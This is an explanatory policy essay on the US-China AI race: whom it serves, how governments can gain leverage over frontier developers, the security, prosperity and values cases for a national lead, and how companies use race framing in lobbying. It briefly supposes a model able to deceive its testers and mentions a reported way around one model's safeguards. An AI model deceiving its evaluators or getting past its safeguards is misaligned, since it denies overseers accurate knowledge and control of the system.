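# Whose interests a national AI race serves, and whether governments can control private frontier developers

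## The parties, the race and what counts as leverage

The national AI race is the competition between states, chiefly the United States and China, to have the most capable artificial intelligence first. Private companies do most of the competing. They pay for the research, own the resulting systems and largely decide when to release them. But governments describe the race in national terms, and since 2025 winning it has been an explicit goal of US policy.

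This arrangement raises two questions. Does such a race serve the people of the racing nations, the companies and their leaders, or neither? And can a government still make those companies obey as their systems approach or pass human ability, even when the order is to switch a system off?

### The parties

The companies at the centre are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general AI models. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. DeepSeek and Alibaba are among their best-known Chinese rivals. The executives who lead these firms, such as Sam Altman at OpenAI, Dario Amodei at Anthropic and Elon Musk at xAI, count as separate parties because their interests can differ from the company's. An executive has a reputation, political influence and personal convictions about AI as well as a stake in the firm.

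Investors supply the money. Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. R. David Edelman, a technology official in the Obama White House, noted in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) that the money for new computing facilities comes largely from established technology firms' advertising and other revenue, and partly from pension funds. Many ordinary people are therefore indirect investors in the race.

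Chip makers, above all Nvidia, sell the processors that AI runs on and can profit whichever developer leads. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services own large computing facilities and rent them out, often to the developers.

In the United States, the White House, Congress, the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) each hold some of the relevant powers. In China, the State Council, the country's cabinet, works under the direction of the Communist Party. The United Kingdom and the European Union matter here mainly as regulators, testers and customers. The last parties are the national publics, on whose behalf governments say they are racing.

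### What the developers build

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, computers process enormous quantities of text and other data and adjust the weights step by step to improve the outputs. Training compute is the total calculation this takes. Training a frontier model can occupy many thousands of specialised chips for months, but the finished weights fit on ordinary storage devices, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

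Inference is running a trained model to produce answers or actions. A single answer takes very little computing power compared with training, but a popular model answers millions of people, and AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) may run for hours at a time. Inference on that scale needs a great many chips too.

Both kinds of work happen in data centres, large buildings full of chips, cooling equipment and power lines. Edelman observed that companies now compare these sites more by the electricity they draw, in megawatts or gigawatts, than by their number of chips. His fellow guest Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, cited estimates that spending on data centres and computing equipment in the United States would reach a trillion dollars or more in 2027. A government can find such a building without much trouble, whereas a copy of the weights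 is far easier to hide.

Developers also differ in whether they publish their models' weights. A company with a closed model keeps the weights and sells access, so it can cut a customer off. A company with an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run them. Edelman compared the closed model to a restaurant and the open one to a recipe. Once people have copied a model's weights, no company or government can recall them.

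The work might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI usually means a system that can do essentially any mental task a human can, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. The second term has become ambiguous in American official usage, because on 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* gives the full text. The order borrows an existing legal definition from the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. An email spam filter would arguably qualify, so American officials who speak of superintelligence may mean only software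 that is already on sale.

### How the race idea entered policy

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council released a national plan for AI, available in English as DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017). The plan aimed for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It described AI as a new focus of international competition and tied it to national security. It also discussed economic growth, an ageing population and public services at length, and acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

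Foreign readers focused on the plan's ambition. The Diplomat's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017) presented it as an agenda for leading the world. Its translators were less sure how to interpret it. In DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*, one of their readings treats the plan as a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot", and another treats it as a bureaucratic manoeuvre by the people who wrote it.

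Transformer, a publication on AI policy, traces what happened next in the United States. The consultancy Booz Allen and the Washington think tank CSIS likened the new contest to the space race in a sponsored magazine article. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), told the Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2021 a national commission on AI led by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called for a five-fold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad controls on China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. ChatGPT appeared a month later, and some senior officials came to fear that AGI was close and that the first country to reach it would gain a decisive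 advantage, a lead large enough to overpower or dictate to all rivals.

Transformer argues that companies promoted the race story because it suited them, and that the story is wrong about China's aims. It discloses that its main funder also funded some of the policy groups that appear to have shaped Biden's approach, so the article's author has a connection to the events described. The sequence of events is sound whether or not one accepts the argument.

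Trump continued to treat AI as a race but changed US policy. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he revoked Biden's executive order on AI. That July, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance". The plan argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap broad economic and military benefits. For Biden's officials, winning had largely meant reaching AGI before China did, but David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said it meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack". That requires selling American chips and software as widely as possible. The two goals can call for opposite policies. Withholding the best chips from China makes much more sense if the goal is to reach AGI first than if it is to gain market share.

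In 2026 the US position became less clear-cut. O'Brien (2026) reported that in May Trump put off signing an order on government vetting of advanced models because he worried that it could dull America's technological edge. He signed a version of it on 2 June, less than two weeks later. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interpreted that order and a national security memorandum of the same month as a "more cautious, custodial stance". Trump still described AI as a race, however. On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The next day Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). In November, at a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he acknowledged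 that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but rejected what he called globalist regulation of any kind (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026).

An executive order of December 2025 gives the clearest official account of why the race is left to companies (Federal Register, 2025). In it, Trump wrote that the country is in a race with adversaries for supremacy and that, to win, American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". His argument rests on the fact that American capital, talent and computing power for AI are mostly in private hands. China's planners made a related choice in 2017, leaving technical direction largely to companies and keeping planning, guidance and security for the state, though the Chinese state intervenes much more than the American government does.

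American developers also race one another. Chan said that their contest to reach AGI first drives their spending on computing. OpenAI would have reason to try to get ahead of Anthropic and Google even if China had no AI industry. A policy that eased the rivalry between states would leave that commercial pressure in place.

### What an interest is, and who acts for whom

Whether the race serves somebody depends on what counts as that person's interest, and the word has at least three meanings in this debate.

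- **Material gain** covers income, jobs, cheaper goods and better medicine. The authors of the Action Plan appealed to it when they promised high-paying construction work and a higher standard of living for all Americans.
- **Safety from harm and domination** covers accidents, attacks and loss of control over AI systems. It also covers subjection to someone else's will, whether that someone is a foreign state, one's own government or a company.
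- **Stated wants** are what people say when someone asks them. In a Quinnipiac University poll that Hindustan Times cites, 71% of respondents preferred stricter limits on AI.

What makes a person richer, what keeps them safe and what they want can conflict. A worker might earn more in an economy full of AI but be less safe in it. A voter might oppose a data centre that would lower her taxes, or support a race that puts her in danger. Executives can face these conflicts too: Amodei has a large financial stake in Anthropic's growth, but he has also asked the whole industry to slow down.

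Publics rely on others to pursue their interests in AI. Economists call this a principal-agent relationship. The principal has an interest at stake, and the agent acts on the principal's behalf but has other aims too. Suppose a homeowner hires a builder to replace a roof for a fixed price. She wants the roof to last thirty years. The builder wants that too, up to a point, but also wants to finish by Friday and spend little on timber. The owner cannot see what lies under the tiles, but she can hire an inspector, hold back the last payment or dismiss the builder. Each of these works better before the old roof comes off.

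The principal-agent relation occurs twice in AI policy, first between the public as principal and its government as agent. The White House's fact sheet on the June memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), describes a line of command that runs from the public through the elected president to the troops. Elections are the public's main way to control its government, but an imprecise one, because a single vote has to cover AI along with taxes, wars and every other issue. Chinese citizens cannot use elections to control their government.

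The government is in turn a principal of the developers, though the term fits less well here. When the Department of War buys an AI system, it is roughly in the homeowner's position, and the memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable or modify a system that American forces depend on. But developers do most of their work for customers and shareholders, and what they owe the government is mainly obedience to the law.

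### The four conditions of leverage

Leverage is a government's ability to make a developer do, in time, what the developer would not otherwise do. It has four conditions.

The government needs *information* about what a developer is training, what the system can do and where it runs. It needs *legal authority*, from a law or contract, to give the order. It needs *means of enforcement*, so that it can penalise a developer that refuses or carry out the order itself. Finally, its officials need the *willingness* to use these powers.

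A government has leverage over a developer only if it has information, legal authority, a practical way to enforce its orders, and the will to act. Officials who learn of a dangerous training run only after the weights have leaked are too late to prevent it, however broad their powers. A well-informed agency without statutory authority can only ask for cooperation. A lawful order achieves little once copies of the model are running abroad. A president who believes that any delay hands victory to China may meet the other three conditions and still not act.

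The order of 2 June 2026 shows that a government can meet some of these conditions without meeting others. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires agencies to design a voluntary scheme through which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other selected partners receive them. The government would gain information about those models if developers take part. The order adds no power to stop a release, and Trump included a clause stating that nothing in the section on the scheme authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

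In 2026 the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, according to the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. Amazon Web Services had reportedly warned officials of a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. This was leverage by the definition above, since a developer did what it would not otherwise have done. But the article describes the authority to decide as unclear, and the process as improvised by cloud companies, developers, intelligence agencies and the White House. It presents such episodes as steps towards soft nationalisation, in which the state controls a company's decisions through contracts, licences, security rules or orders without taking ownership.

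Whether a government has leverage also affects whom the race serves. A national lead benefits the public only if someone accountable to the public can direct whoever holds it. If an American company gained a decisive advantage and no American official could command it, the company's win might not be a win for the country. Beliefs about whom the race serves also affect whether officials are willing to use their leverage. Officials who think the race serves the public will hesitate to slow their own developers. They will be right to hesitate if the race does serve the public, but otherwise they will have given up their leverage for no benefit.

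More government leverage over developers is not always better for the public. Early in 2026, Anthropic and the Department of War disagreed over the company's refusal to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. A government that could always overrule a developer would have imposed its decision immediately. Whether that would have served Americans depends on how faithfully their government was representing their interests.

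## The case that a national lead serves the public

People who think a national lead in AI serves the public usually argue that it might protect the public from rival states, make people richer, or spread their country's values instead of a rival's. Each benefit depends on a different kind of lead. Security depends mostly on having the most capable systems, prosperity mostly on using and selling AI widely, and spreading values mostly on whose systems people in other countries adopt.

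### Security

Advanced AI could help a state break into computer networks, design and direct weapons, and interpret intelligence faster than any human staff. A state far enough ahead in these fields might be able to overpower its rivals or dictate terms to them, and its public would be safer than if a rival held that lead.

American officials tend to make this case briefly. Trump told CNBC in July 2026 that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race", according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson called losing the edge to China a national security threat, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, became head of a new federal AI task force in October 2026. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes him as saying in an interview that "the risk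 of not being first is high". He counts Russia, Iran and North Korea as competitors alongside China, and thinks superintelligence amplifies existing cyber threats, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*.

The most ambitious official proposal predates Trump's second term. In the first recommendation of its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what most people mean by superintelligence. Congress would give the executive branch money and authority for broad multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Secretary of Defense would give AI equipment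 a "DX rating", the highest priority in a system that makes suppliers fill certain orders before others. All 12 commissioners approved the report, and Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had given the security argument its best-known form a few months earlier in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to take over AI research within a few years and then to compress decades of military progress into a short period. He illustrated what such a technological lead could mean with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with far better technology quickly routed a large Iraqi army. He also expected the US government to end up in charge of AI development.

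The argument has four premises:

1. Advanced AI greatly increases a state's power in cyber operations, weapons and intelligence.
2. The country that builds the best AI gains a decisive advantage, because its head start is large enough and lasts long enough.
3. A rival with that advantage would use it against the public, and the public's own state would not.
4. Racing makes it more likely that the public's own state will lead.

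The case for a national lead depends mostly on the decisive-advantage premise. If that premise is false, AI is more like other military technologies in which rivals stay roughly level, and a country can survive being a few months behind. The commissioners wrote that a lead would tip the balance of power particularly in technologies "with first mover advantages", so the case is much weaker if AGI is not one of them.

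A more modest version of the argument requires only a short lead, not a decisive advantage. Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power stations. If an American company has it three months before anyone else, American defenders can repair many of those flaws before attackers have a comparable tool, which could prevent a lot of harm.

A Chinese official could make both versions of this argument equally well for a Chinese lead. Each public may therefore have a reason to want its own country ahead, even if both would be better off without a race.

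### Prosperity

The economic argument is that AI will greatly raise what each worker can produce, and that the leading country will keep more of the gain than countries that buy or copy the technology. The public benefits only if some of that gain reaches ordinary people, which depends separately on wages, prices and taxes.

This case depends on the claim that the leading country keeps more of the gains from AI. If every country gained about equally, an American worker would do as well with a model from Hangzhou as with one from San Francisco. Trump told Pacific leaders in November 2026 that AI was bringing "extraordinary prosperity and growth for people all around the globe", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). If he is right, people can gain a lot without living in the country that leads.

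A country still has good reasons to want to lead in AI. Foreign customers pay the leader's companies, and a country that makes its own technology is harder to cut off from it. Edelman told Brookings that the United States rolled out 5G networks widely but had to rely on hardware made elsewhere, to the despair of its security officials. He now hears a similar worry from European governments, whose companies depend on American models that Washington could restrict.

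But the country that invents a technology isn't always the one that uses it most. The White House summary of the Action Plan itself attributes growth and jobs to the uses of technology. In CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, Richard Gray and Michael Gary found that surveys of adoption conflict. In a 2024 survey, 83% of Chinese organisations used generative AI, against 65% of American ones. Microsoft's 2025 estimates put the United States ahead, with 26.3% of working-age people using AI, against 15.4% in China. Some American companies also benefit from Chinese work. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service.

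Trying to lead also carries an economic risk. Gray and Gary note that American growth in the first half of 2025 was only 0.1% excluding information-processing equipment and software. An economy that relies so heavily on one kind of investment could suffer badly if the returns disappoint. The prosperity argument therefore supports staying near the front and adopting AI quickly more clearly than it supports being first regardless of the risk.

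### Values

People increasingly use AI systems to learn, work and find information, so the norms developers build into them could affect how people live. China requires AI systems to "uphold core socialist values". Supporters of an American lead argue that worldwide use of Chinese systems would spread censorship and surveillance, while American systems would spread respect for individual freedom.

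Developers have made a version of this case. In a late 2024 essay, Amodei favoured "democracies over autocracies" and called for limits on access to chips and chip-making equipment, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He argued from both values and security, wanting democracies to have the upper hand as well as the more attractive product.

The most important premise is that a technical lead spreads the leader's values. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026), Bill Drexel, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, accepts that the contest over values is real but rejects this premise. He points out that American engineers designed the internet to be open and hard to control, but China turned its part of the network into a tool for censorship and surveillance, with help from American companies. He also thinks cheap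 Chinese models could outcompete slightly better American ones.

Drexel wants the United States to decide what democratic AI should look like, build it deliberately and sell it abroad. He also wants the country to shape international controls where they suit American interests. His argument still supports competing with China, but it gives much less support to rushing to build the most capable model.

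Americans also disagree about which values to build into AI. The government's *AI Action Plan* website lists a July 2025 order on "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which many Americans would not regard as a neutral defence of freedom. AI companies may choose values that differ from both the president's and the public's. An American lead would give Americans some influence over these choices only if they could hold the people making them to account.

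### How a lead could buy safety

Some supporters of the race want a national lead because they are deeply worried about AI. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a lead would give the leader time to work on safety when it mattered most. Suppose an American developer's next model might be able to deceive its testers or help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer is a year ahead of its nearest Chinese rival, it can spend six months on testing and repairs and still be six months ahead. If it is only two weeks ahead, it has to choose between that work and staying in front.

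A country can use its lead for safety only if the leading developer recognises the dangerous point before passing it and is willing to give up part of the lead. Its domestic rivals must slow down too. Suppose OpenAI were a year ahead of every Chinese developer but three weeks ahead of Google. If OpenAI stopped alone, Google would overtake it long before any Chinese developer did. The country's developers would therefore have to agree to slow down together, or the government would have to make them. Amodei's appeal in September 2026 is consistent with this, since he asked the whole industry to slow down.

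The history of the atomic bomb gives the argument limited support. The United States had a monopoly for four years and proposed international control in 1946, but the Soviet Union refused. The non-proliferation treaty, inspections and test bans came later, when both countries had the bomb. Drexel still thinks the Manhattan Project was indispensable, because it would have been catastrophic if an adversary had got the bomb first. That is a reason to avoid coming second, but it doesn't show that a lead improves safety.

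So far, the US government has not used its AI lead to slow down. In a July 2026 interview with CNBC, Trump described that lead as substantial and said he wanted to do "as little as possible" on guardrails. He later argued that winning would itself help address the risks. On 30 September, Clayton rejected a pause, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He argued that the United States should promote AI and safety together, as it had with aviation.

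Officials could reply that the dangerous point has not arrived, so slowing down now would waste the lead. That is reasonable if they can tell when that point arrives. Otherwise, they will have a reason to continue when the lead is large and to hurry when it is small.

The government has taken some other safety measures while the United States has been ahead. In September 2026 it agreed with China on a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Six American companies also signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, though IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* notes that the accord creates no enforceable federal requirements.

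### Whether there is a finish line

The main objection to the security argument, and to the hope that a lead will improve safety, is that AI leads don't last. Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years in the technology business in the United States and China, makes this case in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a paper for the Asia Society. Graylin argues that no single threshold will make a country all-powerful, that competitors will copy each advance, and that models will become commodities, so similar that buyers choose mainly on price.

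He estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, even as Washington tightened its chip controls. He says recent Chinese models perform within a few per cent of the American leaders at about a tenth of the price. The favourite model among users of Cursor, a coding tool, changed nearly every month in 2025.

This evidence is stronger on markets than on military power. Users often choose a cheaper model that is good enough for their work, so popularity is a poor guide to who has the most dangerous capabilities. Estimates of the gap also vary widely. Edelman has heard three, six and 18 months. And a difference of a few per cent on a test could matter a great deal if it decided whether a cyber attack succeeded.

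Graylin's argument about deployment is harder to answer. Before an army can use a model, it has to test and approve it and train people to work with it. He says American approval for secret-level work takes more than 12 months, and cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a model that was 20 months old. If the lead is three months and approval takes 12, a rival may have an equally good model before American forces can use theirs. Faster approval would help, but he thinks even superintelligence would give only a temporary advantage unless its holder were willing to launch a devastating first strike and accept the retaliation.

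### What automated research would change

Supporters of the decisive-advantage premise can reply that leads have been short because everyone has advanced at a similar speed. That could change once AI does the research that improves AI.

A lead that matters little today could become very important if AI speeds up research. Suppose the leader is three months ahead when its systems become good enough to speed up research tenfold. By the time its rival reaches the same point three months later, the leader will have made as much progress as would previously have taken thirty months. More generally, if research speeds up by a factor of *k*, a lead of *L* months becomes a gap of *k* × *L* months of progress at the old pace.

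The gap might not last. The rival would still be only three months behind in calendar time, and its own research would soon speed up too. The gap would last only if the leader used those three months to hold the rival back, or if progress kept accelerating so that three months remained a large gap. If research ran short of chips or new ideas, the rival would catch up. It could also steal the leader's model weights. Graylin cites reports that unauthorised people gained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its cyber abilities.

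Drexel accepts that a self-improving system could produce breakaway dominance, but considers it unlikely and says that even many optimistic researchers are increasingly sceptical. Researchers' opinions can't settle the question, because it depends on how much of AI development AI can take over and how far that speeds up the rest, both of which developers can measure.

Faster research would also make it harder to use a lead for safety. In the example, the leader is ahead by thirty months of progress at the old pace but has only three months to test the extra capability. Pausing for a month would give up ten months of that progress. The leader would be under the greatest pressure to continue just as its systems were changing fastest, unless AI sped up safety work as much as everything else.

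### When the case holds

The case for a national lead is strongest when AI can give a decisive advantage, a hostile state might otherwise get it, and racing improves the public's chances of avoiding that outcome. The leader must also be able to protect its model weights from theft. If leads turn out to be short and easily copied, the case is more modest and rests on giving defenders a head start and on any economic benefits of staying near the front.

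In either situation, the state must be able to direct the companies that hold the lead. It has to get the best systems to hospitals, power companies and the armed forces, and stop developers from selling or publishing capabilities that would help an attacker. If it wants to use the lead to improve safety, it has to make several competing companies slow down at once. The public also needs some control over the state, because a government with a decisive advantage over foreign rivals would probably have one over its own citizens too.

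The commissioners' 2024 plan would have given the government some leverage over the companies, since a company that depends on a large federal contract has a strong reason to cooperate. The Trump administration kept the goal of winning the race but left the companies much freer. IANS reported in November 2026 that Washington will depend on developers' assurances until it can independently assess their most advanced systems.

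## The case that the race serves the developers and their leaders

Washington relies on the developers for much of what it knows about advanced AI, and the developers gain when officials believe the race with China is close. Some critics conclude that "we must beat China" is mainly a way for companies to get what they would want anyway, such as fewer rules, public money, and faster access to land and electricity.

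Others go further and say that Americans largely invented the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost the whole story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance. The paper likens the technology industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside information, and something to gain from rivalry, exaggerated foreign threats. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the study behind Transformer's account of the race, so the two sources aren't independent. China's 2017 plan aimed for world leadership in AI, so American companies can't have invented the whole rivalry, though the narrower charge that they use it is easier to check.

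### What the companies asked for

Technology companies were citing competition with China to oppose antitrust law well before ChatGPT. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in 2018, a photographer captured his notes, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology firms, collected this and similar examples in 2023. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said in 2019 that Americans worried about the size of her company should remember that nobody was going to break up the Chinese ones. In 2021 CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper presenting several competition bills as threats to national security. Twelve former senior defence officials followed with a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations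 funded by or linked to the big technology companies.

Sandberg's comparison soon became outdated, as Chinese regulators began fining Alibaba and Tencent. The Biden administration also rejected the logic in a 2021 order, which said the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home.

In 2022, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce warned that a proposed federal privacy law could hold American companies back in their race with China. AI Now replied that China had been building up its own data-protection law. That is good evidence against the idea that China has no rules, but it doesn't settle whether the American bill would have slowed American AI.

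Since 2024 companies and investors have used the race with China to argue against AI regulation. One target was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. In 2025 the American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race. The head of a technology trade group cited the race to defend a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, Lawfare reported. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Senate in May 2025 that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites his statement as an example of race framing in both parties and in industry.

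OpenAI has described what it wants in detail in formal submissions to the White House science office. In March 2025 it sent proposals for the AI Action Plan (OpenAI, 2025), and in October it wrote about electricity and construction (OpenAI, 2025).

| What OpenAI asked for in 2025 | How it brought in China |
|---|---|
| Liability protection and relief from state AI laws for companies that join a voluntary federal scheme | States can enforce their laws more easily against American firms than against Chinese ones |
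| Continued freedom to train models on copyrighted work | Chinese developers will probably use the same material whatever the law says |
| Tax credits, loans and government guarantees for AI infrastructure | Money that the United States fails to attract will go to projects that the Chinese Communist Party backs |
| Special zones with quicker permits and possible exemptions from environmental review | Global competition for AI leadership justifies a national security waiver |
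| A national target of 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year | China added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, and the United States added 51 |

Transformer says that OpenAI uses "beating China" in the March document as a catchphrase to get everything on its wish list. This is mostly fair. OpenAI links each of its five main proposals to China, but not some smaller requests, such as letting families use education savings accounts to train electricians.

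Critics overstate what OpenAI wanted on copyright. Transformer describes a request to roll back copyright restrictions, and Engadget's headline, *OpenAI and Google ask for a government exemption*, makes a similar claim. OpenAI actually asked the government to preserve fair use, the American doctrine that allows some uses of protected work without the owner's consent, and argued that training already qualifies. Google also asked for fair use, plus exceptions for text and data mining. But OpenAI also wanted officials to weigh in on court cases where "pro-innovation principles" were at stake, and to stop other countries from imposing stricter rules on American firms. An author who thinks training on her books is illegal would see little difference between these requests and an exemption.

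The electricity request is harder to dismiss as a pretext, since the gap with China that OpenAI described is very large. But OpenAI also had a strong financial interest in the answer. It was planning nearly seven gigawatts of data centres, costing more than $400 billion over three years, and it wanted Congress to extend a manufacturing tax credit to them. New power lines could also serve households, but as OpenAI noted in March, someone's electricity bills go up to pay for them.

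Some companies have used the race to seek government money more directly. Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public funding to keep up. According to Transformer, one official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion during the same period, and Scale AI won one for $249 million in 2022. These sums show how much money the companies had at stake, but the timing doesn't prove that their argument won the contracts.

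Even public programmes meant to weaken the largest companies' hold on AI can end up paying them. The AI Now Institute cites a planned national computing resource for researchers, which the government would probably have to rent from the same few cloud companies. In a later text, AI Now calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them the patronage of their own government and perhaps of others.

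### Political spending

In August 2025 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). It raised over $100 million to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose policies that it says would help China gain AI superiority. Meta has set up two super PACs. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Qualcomm each gave $1 million to the fund for Trump's January 2025 inauguration, which raised a record $239 million, and Altman personally gave $1 million. These figures come from Transformer. The inauguration gifts are weak evidence about AI policy, because large companies have many reasons to please a new president.

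The spending has not secured a friendly Congress. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Personal access to the president may matter more than donations. Trump put off his vetting order in May 2026, and Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks had pushed for the delay, according to a report by the news site Semafor cited in Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (2026). If the report is right, two company heads and an investor used their access to delay a voluntary scheme hours before the ceremony.

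They did not speak for the whole industry. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were taking part in the scheme, according to a person familiar with the discussions cited in AP's *Trump Pulls Back AI Order over Fears It Could Slow US Technology*. The delay also lasted less than two weeks.

### What executives want

Shareholders and executives both benefit if a company wins public money or avoids a costly law, but their interests can differ on the race itself. A pension fund that owns shares in Microsoft, Google and Nvidia will do reasonably well whichever developer comes first, but badly if they all overspend trying to beat one another. An executive has much more at stake in one company. If it comes first, she may gain a place in history and a say in how people use the technology, and she can't get either by holding shares in a competitor.

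Grace Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, thinks that companies selling services for geopolitical conflict, and the venture capitalists behind them, are probably motivated by profit. But in the early writings of Altman and Amodei, she finds a deep conviction that AI is a winner-take-all contest in which the main danger is an adversary winning. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that both men have said a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones.

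People who sincerely believe in an AI race often stand to profit from it. After Leopold Aschenbrenner published his essays on the coming race, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Transformer reports that it now manages over $1.5 billion. He may believe everything he wrote, and he also stands to make money if he is right.

Werner also observes that in a 2024 Washington Post article calling for heavy investment in AI infrastructure, Altman's "we" covered both himself and the United States. A reader could easily take the choice to be between China and OpenAI. But the United States could lead without Altman, or without OpenAI, and Werner points out that in the Manhattan Project the government told many physicists to comply or step aside.

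American AI developers apply the belief that "it had better be us" to each other as much as to China. Researchers founded Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, alarmed at how fast it was moving. The companies also compete hard for chips and staff. If their only goal were to keep AGI out of authoritarian hands, they could pool both, because it would hardly matter which American company built it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the actual race to AGI is between mostly American companies, "and is being run against each other".

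Suppose the head of one developer thinks that superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if her company builds it first, and a 20% chance if a competitor does. By her estimate, winning would halve the danger, so she might race even if she thought everyone would be safer slowing down together. The head of the competing company could likewise believe that his company is the safer one, though at most one of them can be right. Both would have this reason to race whether or not China was competing.

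### Nvidia and chip sales to China

Nvidia used the language of the race in its campaign to sell AI chips to China, even though the sales could help China compete. It called American export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", according to Transformer. Sacks agreed that it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to have a stronger reason to make its own. At an event covered in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's competitor AMD, accepted controls on the most advanced chips but wanted American technology to spread around the world. Amodei said at the same event that selling such chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country".

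After months of lobbying, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, won a change in policy in December 2025, when the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200, an advanced AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. Licensing records that a House committee chairman later released show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now lists Tencent and Alibaba as Chinese military companies. Nvidia and AMD had shipped none of the approved chips by that date, and Nvidia says that it later stopped sending H200s to China.

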